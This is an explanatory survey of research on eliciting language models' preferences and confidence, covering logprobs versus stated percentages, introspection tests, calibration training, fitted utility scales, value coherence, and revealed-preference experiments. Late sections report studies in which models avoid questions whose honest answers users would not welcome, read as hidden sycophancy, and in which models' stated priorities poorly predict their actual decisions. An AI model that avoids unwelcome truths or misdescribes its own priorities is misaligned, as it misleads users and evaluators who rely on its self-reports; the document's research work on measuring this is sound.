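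When a question has several options, a model can write out a percentage for each. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) had models predict how groups of people, such as Democrats or Republicans, had answered survey questions. It compared the percentages the models wrote with their logprobs and with a form of sampling in which the model writes 30 answers in one reply, such as "ABBBAAB...".

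The error measure was total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, if a model says it would choose debugging 70% of the time and its real choice probability is 64%, the distance is (0.06 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.06. Averaged over three sets of questions, the distances from the human answers were:

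| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Logprobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Stated percentages were the most accurate for all five models. The logprobs did worse than guessing that every option is equally popular, which scores 0.363. Flattening GPT-4's logprobs with a higher temperature improved their score to 0.273, so most of their error came from putting too much probability on one option. Flattening helped Llama much less, improving its score only to 0.469. Some error in the 30 answers is unavoidable, because even 30 perfect draws from the human distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average.

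Meister and colleagues conclude that logprobs underestimate how well models know the opinions of groups. But another of their experiments shows that this doesn't make stated percentages a better measure of a model's own behavior. They told models the probability that a coin lands heads and asked for a flip. The probability of the token for heads was often far from the probability they were given, while the models' stated percentages and runs of 30 flips were both much closer to it.

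Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time and the model answers "heads" with probability 0.99. That token probability correctly predicts that the model will answer "heads" in 99 runs out of 100, but it overstates how often the coin lands heads. A stated confidence of 70% matches the coin but not the model's rate of answering "heads". Likewise, if a model's stated estimate is that it would choose debugging in 70 conversations out of 100, but it then chooses debugging in 99, the observed rate is the better guide to its future choices.

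The 30 answers in one reply aren't a substitute for 30 separate runs either. The model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so it can balance the sequence to look mixed.

### Reading a state or making an inference

A model could estimate how often it would choose debugging by working out what a model like it would probably do, much as a person can guess how often a close friend would choose it. The estimate would be a self-report in a stronger sense only if it came from information about the model's own state that an outsider lacks.

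Linguists met this problem when they began asking models whether sentences were grammatical. They could check a model's replies against its probabilities, which show which of two sentences is more likely under the model. Hu and Levy stated their conclusion in the title of their 2023 paper, *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. Song, Mahowald and Hu followed it with a larger study of 21 open models, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025).

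Song and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature that makes one of them ungrammatical. They measured each model's preference directly by subtracting the logprob of one sentence from that of the other. They also asked the models questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the logprobs of the replies "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the sentences. Every model beat chance by both methods, but the methods agreed only weakly with each other. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

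Low agreement alone could mean that the methods measure different things, since a sentence can be grammatical and still improbable. Song and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. If a model can read its own probabilities, its replies should predict those probabilities better than they predict a near-identical model's. They compared models from the same family, including versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

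A model's replies predicted the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they predicted its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would explain. The researchers report the same result when they asked models directly which word was the more likely continuation. The closest comparisons used fairly small models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so larger models might still have some ability that the test missed.

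There is also evidence that models have self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict features of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as a reply's second character. Each model predicted its own replies better than a different model trained on the same facts did. Song and colleagues object that the two models differed in many ways, any of which could give a model an advantage in predicting itself. They also point out that the models showed little of this ability before special training, so the result is weak evidence about a chatbot that an evaluator questions without such training.

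In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked inside models to see where their stated confidence comes from. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. They considered whether the model works out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or forms an assessment as soon as it has read the end of the answer and retrieves it later.

The experiments supported the retrieval explanation. In one, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity at the line break after the answer to a low-confidence question, then copied it to the same point after the answer to a high-confidence question. The model's stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. In another experiment, they blocked the position where the model writes its confidence from drawing directly on the question and answer. This had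 no more effect than blocking it from an irrelevant token. With a short prompt, blocking it from the line break changed about 21% of the replies, roughly twice as many as blocking it from an irrelevant token.

The stored assessment contained information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's logprobs together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence (a correlation of 0.32), while internal activity at the line break explained 38%. Altering the activity that produces the first word of the answer had no effect on stated confidence. The token probabilities identified right answers slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71), so the additional information did not make stated confidence more accurate overall.

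Kumaran's later study found a similar state in Gemma 4 31B. A simple classifier used the model's internal activity just after it answered to predict whether it would later show that answer to a user, with an AUROC of 0.94. Another classifier predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of only about 0.66. Both used activity from before the model was told it would have to decide whether to show the answer.

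These results fit with those of Song and colleagues. A model's assessment can come from its own internal activity and still match the one a similar model would make of the same answer. Kumaran and colleagues generated each answer first and then pasted it into a new prompt. The internal state after a given text is the same whether the model wrote the text or is reading it, so the assessment can't include a record of having nearly chosen something else. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* found much the same without examining internal activity, since giving models their own answers back changed their average confidence by at most 2.2 points in any test.

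Whether the evaluator asks for confidence in the same conversation or in a separate query matters more when the model uses hidden reasoning. In the same conversation, the model may be able to draw on the reasoning that led it to choose debugging. In a separate query that includes only the answer, it can't tell whether that reasoning was one-sided or almost ended with the poem. Asking in the original conversation is therefore more likely to capture how the choice went, but only for that one run. To estimate the choice probability, the model would have to know how its other possible chains of reasoning would have ended.

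### Training models to state their confidence

Developers can train a model to state better numbers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, had models answer questions and then write a confidence from 0 to 100. Their method reads the probability qᵢ that the model gives to writing each number i, and applies this penalty:

penalty = Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

Here y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the model would write "90" with probability 0.7 and "50" with probability 0.3. If the answer is wrong, the penalty is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64. If it is right, the penalty is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.08. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

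The formula rewards honest estimates. If an answer has a chance η of being right, the expected penalty for stating confidence c is (η − c)² + η(1 − η). Only the first term depends on c, and it is smallest when c is as close as possible to η. For example, a model whose answer has a two-thirds chance of being right does best by always writing "67".

Li and colleagues trained three small open models on one set of questions and tested them on that set and four others. The average calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral 8B, and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5 7B. Llama's error fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on questions like those in the training set, but Qwen's hardly changed on grade-school maths. Stated confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

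The penalty depends on the model's stated confidence and whether its answer is correct, not on the answer's token probability. If a model gives a wrong answer a token probability of 0.99, the training pushes its stated confidence toward 0, and faithfully reporting "99%" would incur nearly the largest penalty possible. Such training can therefore improve calibration while moving the stated confidence further from the token probability.

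The warning in Hsiao's prompt raises a similar concern without any training. It improved calibration by telling the model that it had been overconfident, whether or not it had been. An evaluator who cares about right answers can accept that. But if the same warning can move a model's stated preference for debugging from 85% to 70%, we can't treat either number as a measurement of a fixed internal quantity.

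Training could instead use the model's own behavior as the target. SaySelf, an earlier method that Li and colleagues tested against theirs, based its training targets on the consistency of a model's repeated answers, which is closer to a sampling frequency. The ConfTuner penalty would also work for preferences if y were 1 whenever a fresh run chose debugging and 0 whenever it chose the poem. The penalty would then be lowest, on average, when the model stated its true probability of choosing debugging. Only someone with access to training could do this for a closed model, and the developer would have to check the stated probabilities against new runs after every update, since further training can change a model's choices without changing the probabilities it states.

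## What can choices between pairs and ranked lists reveal?

An evaluator can infer how strongly a model prefers something from many choices between pairs, without trusting the model's own account. Suppose a model picks debugging over writing a poem 64% of the time, writing a poem over writing an essay 70% of the time, and so on for many tasks. The evaluator looks for one number per task that would produce all of these percentages. These numbers, which researchers call a utility model, also predict choices between pairs the evaluator never tested.

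### Turning choices into a scale

The Thurstone model, which dates from 1927, assumes that an option's utility varies from one occasion to the next. Each time the model compares x and y, it draws a utility for each from a normal distribution and picks the option with the higher draw. If μ is an option's mean utility and σ is its spread, then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is 0.84. The denominator is the combined spread of the two options.

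The model chooses debugging over the poem with probability 0.64, and Φ(0.36) is 0.64. Debugging's mean utility is therefore 0.36 combined spreads higher than the poem's. If each task has a spread of 1, the combined spread is √2 and the difference in mean utility is 0.51.

The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, gives each option a single number θ and no spread of its own:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ(x) − θ(y))))

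Here the difference is ln(0.64 / 0.36), or 0.58. It differs from 0.51 only because the two models use different units. The Bradley-Terry formula is softmax for two options, with θ in place of the logit. But 0.58 is smaller than the lead of 0.8 that debugging had when we averaged the logits over both orders, because 0.64 is an average of the probabilities. The same two readings can therefore give different utilities, depending on which average the evaluator uses.

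Testing either model takes at least three options, because some difference in utility will always reproduce the percentage for a single pair. Suppose the language model picks the poem over an essay with probability 0.70, which corresponds to a lead of 0.52 combined spreads. Debugging leads the poem by 0.36, so if all the combined spreads are equal, it should lead the essay by 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88, which gives a probability of 0.81. Bradley-Terry also predicts 0.81. If the language model instead picks the essay over debugging most of the time, no single scale fits its choices.

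With many options, a computer adjusts all the utilities together until the predicted percentages are as close as possible to the observed ones. Only the differences between utilities matter, since adding 10 to every utility would not change any prediction.

### Utility Engineering

Mazeika and colleagues used the Thurstone model to argue that language models have values of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and gave them in pairs to 18 open-weight and 5 closed models. The forced-choice prompt asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. In most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, and they combined the counts from both orders of each pair.

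Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, and testing all of them would take more than a million runs. Mazeika and colleagues began with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, then fitted the utilities. Next they added pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, refitted the utilities, and repeated the process. Close pairs are the most informative. Almost any model will choose a kayak over an asteroid impact every time, so testing that pair reveals little. This method gave more accurate utilities than choosing the same number of pairs at random.

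The researchers tested each fitted scale by predicting which outcome the model would usually pick in pairs left out of the fitting. Accuracy rose steadily with model size. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, the chance of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1%. A model that chose by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles.

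From these results, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. They reported that larger models had more similar utilities, and that their utility for a gamble was closer to the average utility of its prizes. GPT-4o's utilities also changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions inside long software logs. The temperature hardly affected the fitted means, but the number of runs affected them more.

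Their most striking results were exchange rates. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives there:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

That figure depends on how sensitive the model's choices are to the number of lives, as well as on how it ranks countries. If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp(gap / a), where gap is the difference between their values of b. With a gap of 0.23, the rate is 1.26 if a is 1, but 10 if a is 0.1. A model whose choices barely depend on the number of lives will therefore produce large exchange rates from small differences between countries.

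### Indifference or a hidden preference

Some critics objected that many of the measured preferences were weak and dominated by position bias. Mazeika and colleagues replied that a model which picks "A" whichever option is listed first is showing indifference, and that averaging the two orders correctly records this as 50%. In their main example, GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, and answered "A" in both orders. It took the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both when they lowered it to $1,000.

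This shows that GPT-4o's choices depend on the content of the options and that it values the car at somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000. It doesn't show that GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000. If being listed first gives an option a fixed bonus, GPT-4o will answer "A" in both orders whenever the difference in utility is smaller than that bonus. This would happen over a range of prices, and $3,000 could be anywhere within it. Buchanan and Foster found that position bias occurred mostly in choices between options close in utility, which both explanations predict.

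Comparisons with other options can help distinguish between the explanations. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, the two should win equally often against a holiday or a laptop. If the car wins more often, GPT-4o prefers it despite the 50% result. A full utility model already uses this kind of evidence because it fits all the pairs together, so it can rank one option higher even when averaging makes the language model look indifferent between the two. But if position bias turns many close pairs into ties, the fitted differences between those options will be too small.

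### Values or regular answers

A utility model can also closely fit the choices of something that has no values. A program that always picks the longer description would never produce a cycle, apart from ties, and a utility model would predict its choices almost perfectly, but the "utility" would be the length of the text.

The same is true when real language models answer factual questions. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models which of two US cities had the larger population. For some of the models, one ordering was enough to describe the answers, but that isn't evidence that those models prefer larger cities. A fitted scale shows that a model's answers follow an order, and the evaluator has to find out separately what the order represents.

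Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and these worked better in larger models. This evidence is still not decisive, because a similar classifier might predict a city's population without showing that the model cares about population.

Fitted utilities are also easy to change by training. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated assembly of US citizens, and its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to show chosen levels of risk tolerance. These changes could reflect new values or a new habit of answering forced choices. To tell which, researchers need to test the model outside the question format, either on real tasks or with options that the original scale didn't include.

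### One ordering or several

Two studies from 2026 tested whether a single scale describes a model's choices. Chawla and colleagues looked for patterns that random variation around one ordering could not explain. They used four sets of 50 items, or 1,225 pairs per set. The models compared cities and the half-lives of radioactive isotopes, chose the funnier of two jokes, and decided which of two people a runaway car should hit. The researchers used four versions of each prompt, showed each pair in both orders, and labelled the options with random letters.

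Chawla and colleagues tested for a property called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model picks debugging over a poem and a poem over an essay, each at least half the time. It should then pick debugging over the essay at least as often as it made the more frequent of those two choices. They measured how far the models fell short of this on average, then compared that with the shortfall in 1,000 sets of answers simulated from a single ordering.

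Nearly every model fell short by more than the simulations did, even within a single prompt and order. The excess was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is too small to matter in practice. Some models also had cyclic preferences. GPT-OSS 20B would usually sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman before the athlete.

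Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several orderings, each of them consistent. Suppose a model uses each of these a third of the time:

- debugging, poem, essay
- poem, essay, debugging
- essay, debugging, poem

Debugging beats the poem in two of the three orderings, the poem beats the essay in two, and the essay beats debugging in two. The averages form a cycle even though each choice comes from a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in voting in the 18th century.

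To test this idea, the researchers fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry scales. In each comparison, the model picks scale k with probability π(k), and then either tosses a fair coin, with probability α(k), or follows that scale:

P(x over y) = Σₖ π(k) × [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(−(θₖ(x) − θₖ(y)))) ]

A mixture will always fit the data it was fitted to better than a single scale will, so both were tested on how well they predicted choices in held-out pairs, a fifth of the pairs at a time. The mixture usually did at least as well as the single scale, with its largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

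The number of orderings varied with both the model and the task. When the orderings are weighted by how often the model used them, Gemma 4 31B had 1.0 on the dilemmas and 3.1 on the jokes, while the older Gemma 3 12B had 1.9 and 1.0. People who answered the same dilemmas had about 2.6. Their most common ordering, with a weight of 59%, gave priority to protecting children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, gave priority to protecting doctors and executives.

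On factual questions, extra orderings seem to reflect confusion. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. A mixture of orderings is therefore no better evidence than a single scale that a model has values.

Part of this evidence doesn't apply to Mazeika and colleagues' method. Failing the strong test rules out models that give every option the same spread, but the Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own spread. Suppose debugging has a spread of 1 and the poem and the essay each have a spread of 0.1. Debugging's mean utility is 0.36 above the poem's, and the poem's is 0.30 above the essay's. Debugging then beats the poem 64% of the time, the poem beats the essay 98% of the time, and debugging beats the essay only 74% of the time. These choices fail the strong test even though they follow one ordering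 and contain no cycle.

But unequal spreads can't explain cycles like the one in GPT-OSS 20B, because in a Thurstone model the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture only with Bradley-Terry models, so we don't know how much the mixture would improve on a Thurstone model with unequal spreads. They also warn that related errors across several comparisons could look like multiple orderings, and they acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the orderings they found. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on the dilemmas, the estimate was 4.9 out of a possible 5, but in tests on artificial data their method was less reliable when there were five orderings.

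A choice probability of 0.64 could come from a mild preference for debugging in every run or, if the model switches between orderings, from a strong preference for debugging in most runs and for the poem in the rest. A reasoning model could easily switch like this if its choice depends on which chain of reasoning it happens to write.

### Making an option better

In *Incoherent Values?* (June 2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, a model that chooses a reliable generator over a bicycle should also choose an excellent generator over the same bicycle. They started from outcomes in *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After GPT-5.5 checked the order, they kept 100 of these "ladders".

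The researchers compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed statements. They ran each comparison 20 times at temperature 0, ten times in each order. This took 420,000 queries per model and produced 3,000 curves, each showing how often each of a ladder's seven steps beat one fixed statement. A curve passed if the win rate never fell from one step to the next.

When the models saw two steps of the same ladder side by side, they identified the better version with an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 59.5% of the curves passed. This table shows the models the researchers tested with reasoning both off and on. A significant trend means there is statistical evidence that the win rate rises along the ladder.

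| Model | Curves that never fall: reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves with a significant trend: reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
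| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are, that reasoning helps, and that scale matters less. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both modes, which is evidence against a simple link between scale and coherence. Reasoning greatly improved the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models and slightly improved those of two others, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score by 8.8 points.

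The main measure counts a flat curve as a pass, so a model that always picks the fixed statement, however good the alternative becomes, gets a perfect score. With reasoning on, 80.1% of Opus 4.6's curves passed but only 58.0% had a significant trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Switching reasoning on reduced the share of curves with a significant trend in all six models. Some of the apparent gain in coherence from reasoning may therefore come from models becoming less responsive to the differences between steps.

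The measure can also be too strict, because one changed answer out of 20 is enough to fail a curve that otherwise rises. The best-fitting curve that never falls explained 93% of the variation on average, and the step number helped predict held-out choices in about 95% of ladders. The models usually respond to improvements in the right direction, but not reliably enough for an evaluator to trust small differences.

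Coherence also seemed to depend on the subject. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. But the religion category had only one ladder and personal freedom had three, so the wording of a few statements could also explain the difference.

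### Rankings and ratings

Paired choices take many queries, so an evaluator could instead ask a model to rank the whole list. Ajayi and colleagues used both methods when they had GPT-5.5 check their ladders. Comparing the seven steps of a ladder in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, took 42 queries, while ranking them took one.

A single ranking is easy to use because it can't contain a cycle, but this also hides any contradictions in the model's preferences. The ranking can also depend on the order in which the model sees the options. Seven options have 5,040 possible orders, too many for an evaluator to try. Rotating the list seven times puts each option in every position once, which balances out a simple preference for early or late positions and takes a sixth as many queries as the pairs. Rotation doesn't remove the effect of which options appear next to each other.

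The main thing missing from a ranking is strength. "Debugging, poem, essay" is the same list whether the model chooses debugging over the poem 51% or 99% of the time. Repeating the ranking recovers some of this information, since the evaluator can count how often debugging comes above the poem. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole lists, treats a ranking as a series of choices: the model picks a favourite, then a favourite among the rest. With the percentages used earlier, the chance of the list "debugging, poem, essay" is:

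0.55 × 0.70 = 0.39

Debugging has a 55% chance of coming first out of three. If it does, the poem has a 70% chance of ranking above the essay. Debugging, poem, essay is therefore the most likely ranking, but about six runs in ten would give a different one. An evaluator who asked only once couldn't tell how often the ranking would change.

Repeated rankings show more directly than separate paired choices whether a model switches between orderings. Each ranking comes from a single run, so it shows which choices go together. If the model switches, two or three distinct lists should keep appearing. However, a list may not reflect an ordering the model would use elsewhere, because each item the model writes can influence the next.

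Ratings also require only one question per option, and rating options in separate conversations avoids effects from the order in which they are listed. But many options may get the same score. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked 23 human experts to rate 48 principles for educational AI on a scale from 1 to 9. The median rating was 9 in seven of the eight subject areas. These ratings show that the experts valued nearly every principle, but don't show which they would give up if two conflicted. Language models' ratings can vary just as little, as Gemma 4 31B's did when it rated its confidence in its answers. A forced choice makes the model pick one option even when it would rate both 9.

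| Method | Queries for 7 options | Queries for 144 options | Contradictions | Strength of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, once in each order | 42 | 20,592 | Visible as cycles | From repeated runs or a fitted scale |
| Full ranking, once | 1 | 1 | Hidden | None |
| Full ranking, every rotation | 7 | 144 | Visible between lists | Rough, from how often one option is above another |
| Rating each option | 7 | 144 | Visible only against other methods | Stated directly, but ties are common |

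Autenrieth also measured GPT-5.1's preferences among 144 teaching scenarios. The study queried all 10,296 pairs five times in each order, for a total of 102,960 queries. Of the sampled sets of three scenarios, 99.78% had no cycles, and a Thurstone model matched the direction of 92.79% of the choices. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because random answers would avoid cycles 75% of the time and Autenrieth doesn't report testing the fitted scale on pairs left out of the fit. In addition, each principle had one scenario that followed it, one that was neutral and one that violated it, so about two-thirds of the pairs compared scenarios of different types, and many of those choices were probably easy.

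### What missing logprobs change

Autenrieth's study shows that an evaluator can build a detailed utility model from only the letters a language model gives as answers. But if GPT-5.1 had answered without reasoning and returned its logprobs, one query for each order of the options would have given the choice probabilities directly, and the study would have needed only a fifth as many queries.

The difference between counting choices and reading logprobs is greatest when a model always makes the same choice. If it picks debugging over an essay in all ten runs, the count is consistent with any probability from about 0.69 to 1, so the preference could be moderate or overwhelming. With logprobs, the evaluator could distinguish 0.999 from 0.99999, a difference of 4.6 in log-odds.

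Without token probabilities, the evaluator has to find options that fall between the two being compared. In the example, the poem falls between debugging and the essay, and its probabilities of 0.64 and 0.70 imply that debugging beats the essay 81% of the time. At that rate, debugging would win ten times in a row about once in eight attempts, so the direct count of ten wins suggests the true figure may be somewhat higher. Options that are far apart need a longer chain, and the errors add up. If each of ten links has a standard error of 0.2 in log-odds, the whole chain has a standard error of about 0.63.

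If every pair gives a count of 0 or 10, the method reveals the order of the options but not how far apart their utilities are. Any sufficiently large differences in utility fit the data equally well, so the size of the fitted utilities depends on limits built into the software.

Inferring the strength of a preference from other pairs also assumes that the model uses one consistent scale, and the two 2026 studies cast doubt on that assumption. In Ajayi and colleagues' tests, models recognized the better version of an outcome when they saw both versions together, but comparing each version with a third statement could reverse the ranking. With logprobs, an evaluator could check the inferred strength against a direct measurement.

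Token probabilities also offer more ways to correct for position bias. According to *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, methods that estimate the bias and subtract it need the probability of each option, so swapping the options is the only workable remedy for models that return only text. Swapping can still take many queries. The paper cites work by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose one position up to 91.67% of the time, and the bias disappeared only when they combined all 32 versions of the prompt.

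Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used the same method with logprobs to test whether teaching a model false information damages its unrelated preferences. For each version of a model, they chose 12,500 comparisons among 500 items as the fit progressed, and fitted a Thurstone model to the probabilities of the answer tokens. They gave every item the same fixed spread, so all differences in preference strength appear in the mean utilities.

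Their summary measure, decisiveness, is the average of |2P − 1| over pairs of items, where P is the fitted choice probability. A pair with a choice probability of 0.64 contributes 0.28 to the average. Decisiveness is 0 for a model that is indifferent between all options and 1 for a model that always chooses the same item from a given pair. Ordinary training on false documents lowered Qwen3-14B's decisiveness from 0.65 to 0.33. When Nutter and colleagues trained an earlier version of the model and transferred the changes, decisiveness fell only to 0.45.

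Estimating probabilities from counts would make this comparison more expensive and less exact. Running each of the 12,500 comparisons ten times on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $1,650 per model version, assuming 300 output tokens per run. Random variation would also make the model look more decisive than it is. If a model were indifferent between two items, ten runs usually wouldn't split five to five, and |2P − 1| calculated from raw counts would average about 0.25 instead of 0. Fitting all the pairs together removes some of this error, but an evaluator comparing two versions of a model would still need the same number of runs for each.

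This advantage applies only to models that answer immediately. If a model always reasons first, the evaluator would have to repeat each comparison even with access to the logprobs.

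## Do measured preferences predict what a model does?

The utility models in the last section predict forced choices from other forced choices. People who rely on a language model for real work usually care more about which requests it refuses, what it recommends and how well it performs. Evaluators can observe all of this without logprobs, so they can use it to check the preferences they estimate from a model's answers.

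### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is what someone reports wanting, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from that person's choices. Economists generally put more trust in choices that have consequences. A person who says they would give $50 to a charity loses nothing by saying so, and may want to seem generous. If they actually give the $50, they can no longer spend it on anything else.

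When a model chooses between debugging code and writing a poem, its choice is a stated preference if the conversation ends there, and a revealed preference if the model then has to do the task it picked. A revealed preference is stronger evidence because the test is closer to how people use models, and because a model that picks a task only because the answer sounds good must then do that task. But having to do the task deters such answers only if the model prefers doing one task over the other, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

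Researchers don't all use the terms this way. Some call a choice "revealed" when a model makes it inside a detailed story, such as one in which it controls a runaway trolley. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that such a choice is still hypothetical. In their experiments, models had to carry out the task they chose.

### Doing the chosen task

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. In each trial, a model read two tasks, chose one by writing "A" or "B" on the first line, and then started it. The runs cost about $800 in total.

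The first experiment offered two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Each model made 900 choices. At the same output length, models usually picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. This difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason and a less certain 0.58 among the nine that ran without reasoning.

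The researchers call this an aversion to tedium, but the models may instead have been avoiding mistakes. A list of 160 Roman numerals has twice as many chances for error as a list of 80, while a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. Comparing tedious tasks that models usually get right with ones they often get wrong would help separate the two explanations.

In the second experiment, each model picked one question from each of 900 pairs and answered it. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from the website Quora. For the other 20, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then had a model invent questions that would prompt similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all nine categories of Quora questions. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments were unpopular with all 20 models.

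The study reports its results as Elo ratings, a rescaled version of the Bradley-Terry scale. An option rated 100 points above another has a 64% chance of being chosen over it. Questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not welcome scored 310 points lower than otherwise similar questions, which implies that a model would choose them only 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a hidden form of sycophancy, in which a model avoids a subject instead of flattering the user.

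The third experiment used 180 professional tasks from nine industries, in 720 pairs. Models favored technical and scientific work and avoided real estate. They agreed less about the tasks than they had about the questions, with a median correlation between models of 0.53, compared with 0.79. The researchers cut off each reply after 300 tokens but did not tell the models this before they chose.

These choices have a consequence, but their causes remain uncertain. Language models labelled the questions, so a preference that seems to be about unwelcome truths could be about something else those questions have in common. Models may choose the leisure questions because the answers resemble text they already tend to write. Position bias was also severe in some models. On the professional tasks, if two options were otherwise equally attractive, Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first 257 times for every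 time it picked the second. The researchers estimated this bias and removed it from the ratings.

The study also had no matching condition in which models chose without having to do the task, so it can't show whether having to do the task changed any of their choices, or how far models' choices differ from what they say they prefer.

### The gap between what models say and choose

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, measured this gap with medical decisions. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain illness. In a separate prompt, each model had to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They also asked each model how bad it considered a missed illness and a deferral compared with a false alarm.

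Suppose a model rates a missed illness as ten times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring as half as bad as a false alarm. If it estimates a 20% chance of illness, the expected loss, counting a false alarm as 1, is 0.8 for diagnosing the illness, 2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so it should defer. Ruling out the illness would contradict its ratings.

The researchers then worked backward from the decisions to the costs that explained them best. This table shows how often each set of costs led to the decision the model had made:

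| Model | Costs the model stated in general | Costs it stated for the specific case | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time under some conditions, and a rule of always deferring would match those decisions even if the models weren't weighing costs. Even so, the gap for the two versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1 is too large to ignore. An evaluator who asked these models about their priorities would have predicted their decisions badly.

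Two of the four sets of cases used real patient data, but the models' choices did not affect anyone's care. The choices were also sensitive to the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues added each model's own probability estimate to the question, the models became more decisive and the inferred costs changed substantially.

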